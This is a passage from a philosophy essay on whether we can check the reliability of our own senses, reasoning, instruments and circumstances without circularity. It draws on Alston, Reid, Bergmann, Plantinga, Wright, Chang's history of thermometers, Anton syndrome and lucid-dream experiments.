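The drop occurs in arguments of this kind only when the denial of the conclusion predicts the evidence. For example, if a wall is lit by red light, we should expect it to look red. But if there is no material world, we have no reason to expect that anyone will seem to see a hand, so White's calculation does not apply to Moore's proof.

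### Replies to White

In the calculation, your evidence is the proposition that the wall looks red to you. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism* (2015), objects that dogmatists mean the experience itself, whose content is that the wall is red. Having that experience is different from believing that you are having it. The red-light hypothesis predicts that the wall will look red, so the belief that it looks red supports the hypothesis. But the content of the experience contradicts the hypothesis, so Moretti thinks the experience counts against it.

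White had anticipated a reply like this. He argued that if noticing how things look should make you less confident that there is no trick, then surely having the same experience without noticing how things look should too. Moretti answers that this seems obvious only to people who do not already accept the dogmatist's view of experience.

Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* (2016), thinks Moretti has put the mistake in the wrong place. We can use probability theory only to adjust our other beliefs once our confidence in some proposition has changed, so every such calculation must start from a proposition. White started from the wrong one, or at least left one out. A dogmatist should hold that the experience makes it reasonable to raise your confidence in "the wall is red" directly. Suppose your confidence rises to 0.99, and you also take into account that the wall looks red. The only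 other possibility left, a white wall in red light, then gets 0.01. Your confidence in "not a white wall in red light" has therefore risen from 0.95 to 0.99, so 0.95 is no longer a ceiling.

The argument now depends on what made 0.99 reasonable. Miller accepts that the calculation doesn't settle this, and that background doubts affect the figure from outside the mathematical model. He also has to give up the simplest rule for learning from evidence, under which you become certain of whatever you learn. If you were certain that the wall was red, a later report of hidden red lamps could not make you less certain. He prefers Richard Jeffrey's rule, which allows evidence to be less than certain.

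Moretti reports a reply from Silins, who accepts White's calculation but denies that it refutes dogmatism. Silins argues that you may need prior warrant for ruling out a trick even if your warrant for "red" doesn't rest on it. For instance, whenever you have warrant for believing that here is a hand, you also have warrant for believing that you exist, but you don't believe in the hand on that basis. Moretti finds this unconvincing, because the best explanation of the ceiling seems to be that your warrant for "red" does rest on your warrant for ruling out a trick.

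The replies show that probability theory alone does not refute dogmatism, but they are much less help to someone who wants to find out whether the light is red. Pryor agrees that a reason to suspect a trick undermines the experience, and looking at the wall again can't remove that suspicion. McBride, in *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'* (2017), quotes Martin Davies's related point that even if I have warrant for a premise, I can't always use it to settle a question, because treating the question as open may prevent me from treating my experience as evidence. Anyone who seriously asks whether the light is red needs another test, such as holding white paper against the wall. Whether other people need prior warrant to trust their eyes is a separate dispute.

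### Degrees of independence

The borrowed tape can help the carpenter check her own, despite the regress. Suppose she gives each tape a 0.8 chance of being accurate, and a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more or less likely. Suppose also that two faulty tapes agree half the time, and that a faulty tape never agrees with an accurate one. If her tape is accurate, the chance that the two agree is 0.8. If it is faulty, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Agreement therefore raises her confidence in her own tape from 0.8 to about 0.97, as much as the steel bar did.

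If the two tapes came from the same batch, and so were either both right or both wrong, they would be certain to agree and her confidence would stay at 0.8. If she thought there was an even chance of that, agreement would raise her confidence to about 0.87. In this sense independence comes in degrees, depending on how strongly faults in the test correlate with faults in the thing tested.

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but still ask where the carpenter got the figure of 0.8 for the borrowed tape. Unless she has reason to think the tapes are more likely to agree when hers is accurate than when it isn't, their agreement gives her no evidence that hers is accurate. So tests in a regress can support one another, but only if she already has some warrant for trusting them.

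Even asking a source about its own reliability can be slightly informative. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. If the three types are equally common, this answer raises the probability that he is a knight from 0.33 to 0.4, because half the fools would have said no. It doesn't distinguish knights from knaves, who would both say yes. Barnett is right that the visitor should not simply believe the stranger. An eye test is more useful because people with poor sight usually fail it.

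Whether one warrant rests on another looks more like a yes-or-no question once we have fixed the doubt, the evidence and the background knowledge. Jackson argues in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* that the debate about easy knowledge is really about this order of priority. But a test that depends on what we already know can still add to it. Wright imagines being told that a small flock of restless sheep has fewer than thirty members, then counting them and getting 28. Without the report, he might not have trusted his count enough to conclude that there were fewer than thirty, yet the count seems to strengthen the support for what he was told. He offers the example tentatively, and it works only because a miscount and a false report would have different causes. Someone who wonders whether she is dreaming has no such separate causes to rely on.

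## Presuppositions about one's own faculties

A person who says she can trust her eyes might mean that they are working now, as she reads the thermometer, or that eyesight is generally reliable. If she is doing philosophy, she might also mean that her senses, memory and reasoning together lead her to the truth far more often than not. Eye clinics can test whether her eyes are working now. It is harder to say how anyone could test the general reliability of eyesight, and harder still to say how anyone could test all our faculties at once.

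### A visit to the oculist

In his half of Wright and Davies, Wright points out that he could have an eye doctor check whether his eyes are working. If the examination went badly, he would have to give up something he had presupposed when he counted his books. But he also has to read the doctor's report, which presupposes that his eyes are working at that moment. Like Wittgenstein, Wright thinks that every test leaves something untested, so checking the test in turn starts a regress.

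The eye test is still a good test. Suppose the bottom line of the chart has five random letters, each from a set of ten. A patient who can't read them and guesses will get all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. He also doesn't need his own sight to learn the result, because the oculist can tell him. He then relies on his hearing and on the oculist's eyes and honesty.

Whether that makes the test an independent check depends on why he went. If street signs have started to blur while voices sound as clear as ever, he has more reason to trust his hearing than his sight, and the oculist's verdict can settle the matter. If he has no specific worry, he has no more reason to trust his ears than his eyes, and a hearing test would only raise the same question about some other faculty. Wright's regress of checks is most convincing when the inquirer has no specific doubt, because a specific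 doubt gives him a reason to suspect one faculty and go on trusting the others.

Most people would say that they trust their eyes because their eyes have worked well so far. Wright asks whether they have checked this independently many times. Even if they have, they now rely on their memory of the results, so nobody can use the past record of sight without trusting a second faculty. The record still has some value, since sight and memory can fail for different reasons.

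### Alston's goldfinch

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) asked how we could support the claim that sense perception is reliable. Perception is reliable in his sense if the beliefs people form in the usual way from sense experience are, or would be, generally true in the sorts of situations they normally encounter. It can be reliable even if it would mislead us in a world run by a deceiving demon.

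The simplest evidence that perception is reliable would be a track record. You look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside, and I look too, to see whether you are right. If we do this for a large sample of such beliefs and 97% turn out to be true, we seem to have excellent evidence that perception is reliable, but I used perception to check each belief.

Alston considers several ways around this problem. I could send someone else to look, but she would use her senses too. A camera could photograph the garden, but somebody would have to look at the photograph, or at the dial of whatever machine analyses it. He even imagines an ecology as exact as the astronomy people used to locate Neptune before they had seen it. Such a science might imply that there was a goldfinch at the window, but scientists would have built it on observations, and I would need further observations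 to apply it to my garden.

Other arguments appeal to the success of perception, which allows us to predict and control events and usually leads independent observers to agree. But we have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to other people to find out whether they agree with us. Alston also discusses a Wittgensteinian argument that unless our senses were reliable, we could not have a common language, and so could not ask whether they are reliable. He replies that we know only from observation that people need their senses to acquire a language, and that reflection alone cannot rule out that we are born with one.

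He admits that he has not ruled out every possible argument, and that someone might still prove the senses reliable by pure reasoning, as Descartes tried to. He calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

When only eyesight is in question, we can check some of what we see by touch. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, but running a hand along it shows that it is straight. Touch can confirm the shape, size and position of things within reach, though not the colour of a wall or the existence of a star. As with the carpenter's borrowed tape, agreement between sight and touch is good evidence if the two are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

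Alston concedes in a footnote that someone who looks at a typewriter may be assuming only that vision is reliable about objects of that sort. But a complete argument for the reliability of sense perception would have to cover every sense and every kind of object, so its assumptions would add up to the assumption that perception is reliable. We can use touch to check sight, and sight to check touch, but we can't check both without relying on at least one of them.

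Other people's reports help in much the same way. The chemist John Dalton told a Manchester society in 1794 how he had discovered that he saw colours unusually. A geranium that looked blue to him in daylight looked red by candlelight, and of the friends he asked, only his brother saw the same change. Dalton could discover this fault because his hearing and the rest of his eyesight worked, which let him learn what his friends saw and find the flower.

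### What a circular argument can do

Alston distinguishes the goldfinch argument from one that lists its conclusion among its premises. Nothing in the record states that perception is reliable, but we assume in practice that it is when we accept the entries. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, and he thinks an argument with this fault can still give someone warrant for its conclusion.

His reasoning depends on a principle like Pryor's, on which the way things look is enough for warrant unless you have strong reason to distrust it. You can then have warrant for each entry in the record before you have any warrant for thinking perception is reliable, and infer its reliability from the entries.

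An opponent might insist that looking is never enough unless you already have warrant for the principle that looking is reliable. Alston replies that if looking needs the support of such a principle, then looking together with that support should need a further principle that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. Since we have to stop somewhere, he suggests stopping at the start, by letting looking be enough without the principle.

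The reply shows that we can't demand a prior principle at every stage, but the goldfinch record still feels just as much like Roxanne's bootstrapping. Alston felt this too, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his later complaint that the argument offers "a stone instead of bread". If crystal-ball gazing were reliable, we could show that by its record as well, so the argument doesn't help us tell good sources from bad ones. Lynch and Silva (2016) think he was right to be uneasy, and argue that his view has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

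Alston acknowledged from the start that the record can't persuade someone who distrusts the senses even in practice, because that person won't accept the entries. It can only help someone who already relies on her senses move from unspoken trust in them to an explicit belief that they are reliable.

### Asking a liar whether he is honest

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had already raised the problem for all our faculties together in *Judgment*, an essay he published in 1785. One of his first principles of knowledge was that the faculties by which we tell truth from error do not deceive us. He argued that nobody can prove this, because anyone who assesses a proof has to trust the faculties she assesses it with, just as anyone who asks a man whether he is honest has to trust the man's answer.

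Reid was criticizing Descartes, who worried that some malignant being might have given him misleading faculties. Descartes tried to remove the doubt by proving that there is a God who does not deceive. Reid objected that if our faculties might be misleading us, they might be misleading us about that proof too. *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* (Alston 1985) quotes Reid as saying that we must trust our faculties "until God gives us new faculties to sit in judgment upon the old".

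Reid did not think this was a reason to distrust them. He argued that a sceptic who trusts reason but demands proof that the senses are reliable is being arbitrary, because reason and perception "came both out of the same shop". Alston develops this into a dilemma for the sceptic. If she trusts none of her faculties, she can't argue with us. If she trusts some of them without proof, she has no good reason not to trust the rest.

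Neither half of Reid's dilemma is decisive. A sceptic who trusts no faculty could still use our premises to show that we lack warrant by our own standards. And two faculties with the same origin may have very different track records. But Reid is right that the lack of a non-circular proof can't make the senses less trustworthy than reason, because reason has no such proof either.

His comparison with the suspected liar is also less discouraging than it seems. An honest man and a liar will both say they are honest, like the knights and knaves on Barnett's island. But *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes between trusting a witness solely because he vouches for himself and judging his reliability from a rich body of his testimony. A barrister who asks a suspected liar two hundred questions about one evening may well catch him lying from his answers alone.

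We can question our faculties in a similar way. Alston points out that we might have remembered discovering facts which imply that memory is unreliable, or that scientists studying perception might have found no regular connection between people's perceptual beliefs and their surroundings. Neither has happened. He doesn't treat this as proof of reliability, but it could have turned out otherwise, whereas Roxanne's records were bound to agree with her gauge. It gives little protection against errors that are fully consistent with each other, just as cross-examination may not expose a liar whose story is fully consistent.

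People can detect smaller faults this way. A man who finds appointments in his diary that he can't remember making may conclude that his memory is getting worse, but he still relies on memory to recognise his own handwriting and to recall that he used to forget less.

### Bergmann on harmless and harmful circles

In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Michael Bergmann argues that whether a circular argument is harmful depends on the person using it. If I believe that my eyesight is unreliable, or doubt it enough to suspend judgement, looking at more things can't help me, just as looking again can't settle whether a wall is lit by red light. But if I consider the possibility that my eyesight is unreliable without being moved to doubt it, Bergmann thinks I can use its track record to learn that it is reliable.

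Bergmann also thinks that everyone who wants to avoid scepticism must allow some circles of this sort. He cites Ernest Sosa's comparison with a patron saint of modesty who blesses all and only those who do not bless themselves. No such saint could exist, so there is no point in regretting the lack of one. Similarly, no one could know that all her ways of knowing are reliable without using at least one of them, and Bergmann adds that this would be true even of God.

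Roxanne is a problem for this view because she does not doubt her gauge, yet has no idea whether it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as disturbing that people in her position could gain knowledge so easily because they have no doubts. Bergmann also accepts that a crystal-ball gazer whose visions were consistent and confirmed one another could say about gazing everything he says about perception. He would still say that her beliefs are unjustified because gazing is unreliable, but he may be unable to convince her. Bondy argues that both Alston's and Bergmann's defences of circular arguments face serious difficulties.

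According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), part of Bergmann's defence is that people do not usually doubt their faculties, so they rarely need a circular argument to answer such doubts. That seems true, but it limits what he has shown, because an argument that helps only people without such doubts can't show whether they should have them.

### Blindness that the patient denies

Some people have lost their sight and don't know it. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain makes patients blind, but they deny it and invent descriptions of what they "see". Their eyes may be healthy and their pupils may still react to light. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects while insisting that she could see. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022)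 describes a man of the same age who had suffered a stroke and said that he could see, although he made no eye contact and did not blink when something moved towards his eyes, and an examination found defects in all four quarters of his visual field.

Few patients with cortical blindness (blindness from damage to the brain's visual areas) seem to be in this position. Aldrich, Alessi and colleagues (1987) studied 25 of them in *Cortical blindness*. Three denied that they were blind and another four were unaware of having lost sight, which is still 28% of the group.

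If such a patient says "my eyes have always worked", he may be right about the past 80 years, and it is also true that eyesight is generally reliable. He is wrong only about whether he can see now, and neither his record nor the general truth reveals the mistake. A doctor can find it by holding up fingers in different parts of his visual field. Even an observer may need this test, since *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* warns that a patient's denials and confident behaviour can hide how badly he sees.

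The patient also has an independent check on his sight, since he can hear what the doctor tells him and feel the furniture he walks into. He still does not conclude that he is blind, and nobody knows why. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the theory that the injury disconnects parts of the brain from one another. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* lists memory loss, confusion and a fault involving a "visual monitor" among the possible explanations.

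If one injury affects both a person's sight and his ability to notice whether he is seeing, he can't check his sight by whether it seems fine to him.

In his 2006 book *Justification without Awareness*, Bergmann counts a circle as harmful not only when the person has doubts but also when he ought to have them. The patient has no doubts, but he surely ought to, given the doctor's verdict and his bruised shins. Without the second condition, the patient could safely use what he seems to see to show that he can see.

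Graham and Pedersen (2020) explain in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* that, for Tyler Burge, a perceptual belief has warrant when it comes from the normal exercise of a reliable ability. The believer doesn't need an argument that the ability is reliable, which is why young children and animals can have such warrant. The Anton patient's visual ability is not functioning normally, so on Burge's view his beliefs about what is in front of him lack this sort of warrant even before he meets the doctor, however confident he feels.

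### The oxygen-starved pilot

Philosophers use another example of hidden failure to study higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged her other evidence. Adam Elga introduced the example in *Lucky to Be Rational*, an unpublished 2008 paper. In one version, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then learns that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's judgement while they feel well. The US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to expect only about three to five minutes of useful consciousness at 25,000 feet without extra oxygen.

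Suppose that pilots in her condition get such sums right half the time. She could check her answer by putting on an oxygen mask, waiting, and then redoing the sum, or by asking someone on the ground to do it. Redoing it without the mask would be a poor check, since whatever caused a mistake the first time could easily cause it again. Arguing that her judgement must be fine because her sum is correct would be even worse.

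The difficult case is when her original sum was right. David Christensen, in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), argues that she should still become less confident, and that this requires setting aside her own calculation when she judges how likely she is to have made a mistake. Oddly, she then ends up less confident than the fuel figures warrant. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010), suggests instead that a pilot who ignores the warning may still know that she has enough fuel, but is being unreasonable because the same stubbornness would lead her to make mistakes on other flights.

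Christensen gives better advice for a pilot in the air, because the pilot can't tell from the inside whether she got the sum right. Lasonen-Aarnio may still be right that good reasoning doesn't stop being good when someone casts doubt on it.

The pilot also has to reason about the warning, even though it concerns her reasoning. This can still work, because "I am very high, so I should put on my mask" is a much easier inference than the fuel calculation. She has less reason to doubt it, so she can use it to protect herself against mistakes in harder reasoning.

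### Plantinga's argument against trusting everything at once

Alvin Plantinga's *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) presents an argument that seems to give a person reason to doubt her own faculties and leave her with nothing less doubtful to check them against. It is aimed at people who accept both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God.

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low, or else nobody can say what it is.
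2. Someone who accepts both views and sees this has a reason to give up her belief that her faculties are reliable.
3. That is also a reason to give up every belief her faculties have produced, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.

Plantinga concludes that nobody who understands his argument can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution. He believes that God gave us reliable faculties, and he doesn't object to evolution itself.

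His main reason for the first step is that natural selection acts on behaviour, so it favours true beliefs only if they improve behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man named Paul who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Paul's false belief makes him run, so he survives.

In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga argues that if naturalism is true, a belief affects behaviour through its physical properties in the brain, whether or not its content is true, so we should give each belief a 0.5 probability of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters are true is then less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

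This tiny number comes entirely from assuming that each belief has a 0.5 chance of being true, independently of the others. If the chance were 0.8 instead, at least three quarters of the beliefs would almost certainly be true. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga would have to show that creatures with false but equally useful beliefs were likely to arise, not just imagine such beliefs. Paul's strange belief saves him from tigers only because he also has a strange desire, and a creature would need many such lucky pairings to survive an ordinary week.

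The evolutionary defence of our faculties is that our ancestors would have died out if their beliefs about their surroundings had been mostly false. Alston pointed out that this defence is circular, since we learned what helps species to survive by using our senses. He saw the same problem with the religious defence that God would not have given us untrustworthy faculties, because we would have to rely on those faculties to know how God can be expected to act. Plantinga can reply that he is claiming only that a believer in God lacks the naturalist's special reason for doubt, not offering a proof.

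In a second group of replies, philosophers grant that reliability is improbable given naturalism and evolution alone, but deny that this settles whether our faculties are reliable. Any one ticket is unlikely to win a large lottery, yet I can know that Ann's ticket won if I read it in the newspaper. Bergmann replies in this way in *Commonsense Naturalism* (2002), arguing that naturalists can have the same evidence for the reliability of their faculties that Reid thought everyone has. This evidence doesn't come from an argument, and it may be strong enough to outweigh a low probability.

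Plantinga answers that this evidence also comes from the faculties in question. He compares the naturalist to someone who has taken a drug that makes most people's faculties unreliable. If everything still seems clear to her, that shouldn't reassure her, because it would probably seem clear even if the drug had made her faculties unreliable.

Plantinga is right about the drug. But the person who took it learned what it does from people whose minds it hadn't affected, or from what she found out before she took it, so her reason for doubt doesn't depend on her present state. The naturalist has no such independent source. She used her own faculties to learn about evolution and to follow Plantinga's reasoning about probability, so if she stops trusting them all, she also loses her grounds for the first step of his argument.

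### Nothing left to judge with

Katia Vavova makes a more general version of this point in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014). She discusses the argument that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us survive and reproduce, so we have reason to think those beliefs are mistaken. To assess this argument fairly, we apparently have to set aside the beliefs in question. But if we set aside every belief about what is right or good, we can't tell whether evolution pushed us towards the moral truth or away from it. For example, we could say that evolution made us care about our children, but not whether caring about them is good.

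She therefore distinguishes between having good reason to think that we are mistaken and merely lacking an independent reason to think that we are right. We can acquire good reason to think that we are mistaken only if we keep some beliefs to judge by. The pilot has good reason to think she may be mistaken because she still trusts what she knows about altitude and oxygen. Dalton had good reason to think his colour vision was unusual because he trusted his friends' descriptions. Someone who sets aside all her beliefs and ways of reasoning has nothing left by which to judge herself unreliable.

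Vavova's point is a strong reply to anyone who claims to have discovered that all our faculties are bad. It is much less effective against a sceptic who only asks what independent reason we have to think they are good. If we set everything aside, we can't answer that question either. Wright, Alston and the sceptic disagree mainly about whether we need an answer in order to rely on our faculties.

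## Presuppositions about circumstances and instruments

A person with excellent eyesight can still get the colour of a wall wrong if she sees it in red light, even though an eye doctor would find nothing wrong with her eyes. Stine (1976) quotes David Armstrong, who thought that being reliable only in a certain sort of environment was no conclusive objection to a thermometer. A mercury thermometer, for example, is useless below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. Armstrong wanted to treat beliefs the same way, so that people can know things by methods that work only in certain surroundings, provided they are in those surroundings. Anyone who relies on such a method presupposes that her surroundings are of the right sort, and she may want to check whether they are.

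### Painted mules, a stranger and a red light

The example of zebras that might be disguised mules comes from Dretske's *Epistemic operators* (1970). In the passage, which Vogel quotes at length, the zebras are in a pen with a "Zebras" sign.

The sign is a poor check, because a zoo that painted its mules would presumably also put up the sign. Rubbing the animals with a wet sponge would be better, if the paint isn't waterproof. The DNA analysis that Wright mentions would be better still, but it assumes that the sample came from these animals, that the laboratory hasn't mixed up its samples, and that the comparison sequence came from a real zebra. Somebody must once have identified that zebra without a DNA test, probably by looking at it. But they did so somewhere else, so paint in this zoo can't have misled them.

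Most visitors do none of this. Stine thinks they can still know that the animals are zebras, although they have no particular evidence against their being painted mules. A visitor who becomes suspicious can check whether the animals are painted mules, whether or not Stine is right.

In one of Wright's examples, I ask Smith the time, and he glances at his watch and says "Eight o'clock". I presuppose that he is telling the truth. Asking him whether he is lying would be no use, but I can look at the station clock. I then have to assume that the clock is right, but I no longer have to assume that Smith is honest. If the clock agrees with him, he was probably telling the truth, because someone who made up a time would rarely hit on the right one. If it disagrees, I still have to find out whether Smith lied or his watch is wrong.

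I can look at the time myself instead of taking Smith's word for it. For most of history and geography, I can only compare what one person tells me with what others tell me. This can still expose a liar, as long as the others didn't get their information from him.

Someone who suspects that a wall is lit by red light can hold a sheet of white paper against it. She has to know that the paper is white, because pink paper in ordinary light and white paper in reddish light may look alike. If she isn't sure, she can take the paper to the window and look at it in daylight. That assumes that daylight shows colours as they are. It is hard to say how she could check this, since the colour a thing looks in daylight is roughly what we mean by its real colour, and we use daylight as the standard for judging other lights.

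### Thermometers without a standard

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a standard and correcting for any difference, as the carpenter did when she laid her tape against the certified steel bar. Somebody had to measure the bar against something too, and eventually no better standard is left. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes what scientists did in this position in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that each workman marked his thermometers by a standard he kept himself, without any agreement with the others.

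A common temperature scale needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. The boiling of water seemed to be one, but when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point (Granados Mateo, 2026, *How scientists made temperature measurable*). The boiling point varies with air pressure, and it also seemed to vary with how the water boiled. After the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. The steam above boiling water turned out to be steadier in temperature than the water, so scientists used steam at a standard pressure instead.

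Investigators did not need an accurate thermometer to discover that the temperature of boiling water varies. If the mercury in an unmarked tube repeatedly stands higher in one pot than in another, the pots differ in temperature, but it is harder to determine by how much.

Suppose we mark the freezing and boiling points of water on thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, and divide the space between the marks on each into 100 equal degrees. All three are right at both ends of the scale, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, according to figures from Chang reproduced in the NYU notes. A doctor who tests her thermometer in melting ice has therefore tested it only at 0°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, we would have to measure each liquid's temperature as well as its volume, which requires a thermometer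 we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning "to do with laws".

De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he thought must end up exactly halfway between them in temperature. On his scale of 80 degrees, that was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree whether the water is hot or cold. The chemist John Dalton objected that mixing water was of little use until someone had settled whether this was true, but settling it would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

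In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault settled for testing whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. He reasoned that if they didn't, that type couldn't be giving the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C.

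Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't show that a type is correct. If air expands unevenly, air thermometers may agree with each other and still all be wrong. Regnault also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees. The test also depends on the assumption that a body has only one temperature at a time. When two thermometers in the same bath disagree, we conclude that at least one is wrong, never that the water has two temperatures. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, although he allows that it could be false.

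Agreement between instruments of different types is better evidence than agreement between instruments of the same type, because they are less likely to share a fault. Granados Mateo describes how the physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which works by electricity, and got roughly −40°C from all of them. None was known to be reliable at such temperatures, but it would have been a strange coincidence if three unrelated faults had produced the same reading.

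Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to correct for a small amount of air in its connecting tubes. This was reasonable because mercury and air agree well at low temperatures and the correction was small. No one ever had an independent check in the strict sense, with presuppositions more secure than the thing tested, so they were in a regress of checks. Wright is correct that such a regress never ends in complete security, but people can learn a great deal from it, and these scientists found and removed errors of several degrees.

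### The dream argument

Regnault had to be awake to read his thermometers. Dreaming is a harder case than bad light or a bad instrument because it both disables the dreamer's senses and replaces her surroundings with imaginary ones. Descartes remembered dreaming that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was undressed in bed. According to *Scepticism and Dreaming* (Wright 1991), Descartes could not have known for certain, by examining the experience, whether he was awake or dreaming. Whether an experience is a dream depends on its cause, which the experience itself can't reveal.

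Wright's version of the sceptical argument, somewhat simplified, goes like this:

1. If I get warrant for a claim by carrying out a procedure, it is no stronger than my independent warrant for thinking that I carried out the procedure properly.
2. If I only dreamed that I carried it out, I did not carry it out properly.
3. So no procedure can give me warrant for thinking that I am awake unless I already have some.
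4. So I have no warrant for thinking that I am awake.
5. I can work out that if perception is now able to give me warrant for new beliefs, I am not dreaming, because dreaming excludes perceiving.
6. So if perception could give me such warrant, I could also have warrant for thinking that I am awake.
7. So perception gives me no warrant for anything I could learn only by perceiving.

The first premise sounds like common sense. If I suspect that I measured a skirting board carelessly, I should trust my measurement less. The premise causes trouble when I try to check whether I am awake, because I might dream the whole check, whether I pinch myself, telephone a friend or look up the symptoms of being asleep.

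Step 6 relies on two further principles, closure and the principle that if warrant for a belief is available to me, so is warrant for thinking that it is available. Philosophers have questioned both, but Wright thinks that doubts about them are not enough, since the sceptic could still ask what warrant we have for rejecting them.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because I might have a warrant that I never had to acquire. Wright's theory of entitlement depends on that possibility.

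Wright also has to explain why the argument is about warrant rather than reasonable belief. Someone who vividly dreams of rain may reasonably believe that it is raining, and the belief may even be true. But anyone who knew where the belief came from would give it no weight. In this paper, Wright calls a belief "warranted" if it is reasonable and its origin doesn't discredit it in this way.

### Coherence and maundering

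Most people would reply that dreams are muddled and waking life is not. Wright describes sitting in his office with a drink that looks, smells and tastes like coffee, and remembering that he switched on the computer and hung up his coat. He agrees that this makes it reasonable to think he is awake.

Suppose waking life is always orderly, only one dream in twenty is, and I start with a probability of 0.8 that I am awake. When I notice that everything is in order, the probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 0.99. But the sceptic is asking about a dream that is as orderly as waking life. If all dreams were like that, noticing the order would leave the probability at 0.8. I also got the figure of one in twenty by comparing remembered dreams with remembered waking experiences, so I was already assuming that I had sometimes been awake.

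Wright's own reply in 1991 extended the argument until it undermined itself. Mathematicians sometimes dream they have proved a theorem and wake to find the proof is nonsense. Wright first considered arguing that dreaming excludes sound reasoning just as it excludes perceiving, but he gave this up because some dreamers may reason perfectly well. So he defined a state called maundering, in which everything seems normal to a person who is neither perceiving nor reasoning competently. I can't test whether I am maundering, because I might only be maundering through the test. If the dream argument is sound, a parallel argument shows that reasoning gives me no warrant for anything, including the premises of that argument.

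O'Hara (1993) objects that if we can't be confident that we are not in such a state, Wright can't be confident in his own argument either. This objection seems right if Wright wanted to reassure himself that he was reasoning well, but it is less damaging if he wanted only to show that something must be wrong with the sceptic's reasoning. Still, Wright insists that a good reply to a paradox must explain which step fails, and the example of maundering doesn't do that, though he suspects step 4.

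### Finding out that one is dreaming

People sometimes realise during a dream that they are dreaming. According to The Brains Blog's *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*, people in these lucid dreams know that they are asleep in bed while the dream continues. Petkovic argues that such knowledge is possible but does not defeat scepticism about dreaming.

A dreamer can find out that she is dreaming even if nobody can find out that they are awake. Suppose I seem to flap my arms and rise into the air, and I conclude that I am dreaming. By Wright's first premise, I should ask whether I really carried out this test or only dreamed it. If I only dreamed it, I am dreaming, so my conclusion is true. Now suppose I flap my arms, stay on the ground and conclude that I am awake. If I only dreamed this test, my conclusion is false.

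The first premise therefore has an exception, but the exception doesn't help anyone show that they are awake. Failing to fly is slight evidence of being awake, since people sometimes fly in dreams, but it is no evidence against being in a dream in which one fails to fly.

### Asking sleepers to do sums

Lucid dreamers can tell other people that they are dreaming. Most lucid dreams occur during REM sleep, which paralyses most muscles but not those of the eyes, so a sleeper can move her eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used these signals to question sleepers. Four teams, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, worked with 36 people. One was a 19-year-old American who had reported only two lucid dreams before. During REM sleep, he signalled that he was dreaming,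 and the experimenters asked him aloud for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he moved his eyes from left to right twice.

The sleepers signalled a lucid dream in 26% of the 57 sessions. During those dreams, the teams tried to communicate 158 times. They got 29 correct answers, from six people, and five wrong ones. Guessing would not explain this, because the sums had at least four possible answers, so a guesser would be wrong about three times as often as right. The raters could not agree on the response in about 18% of the attempts, and there was no response in 60%. In another 379 attempts, with sleepers who neither signalled a lucid dream nor reported one afterwards, the teams got one correct answer.

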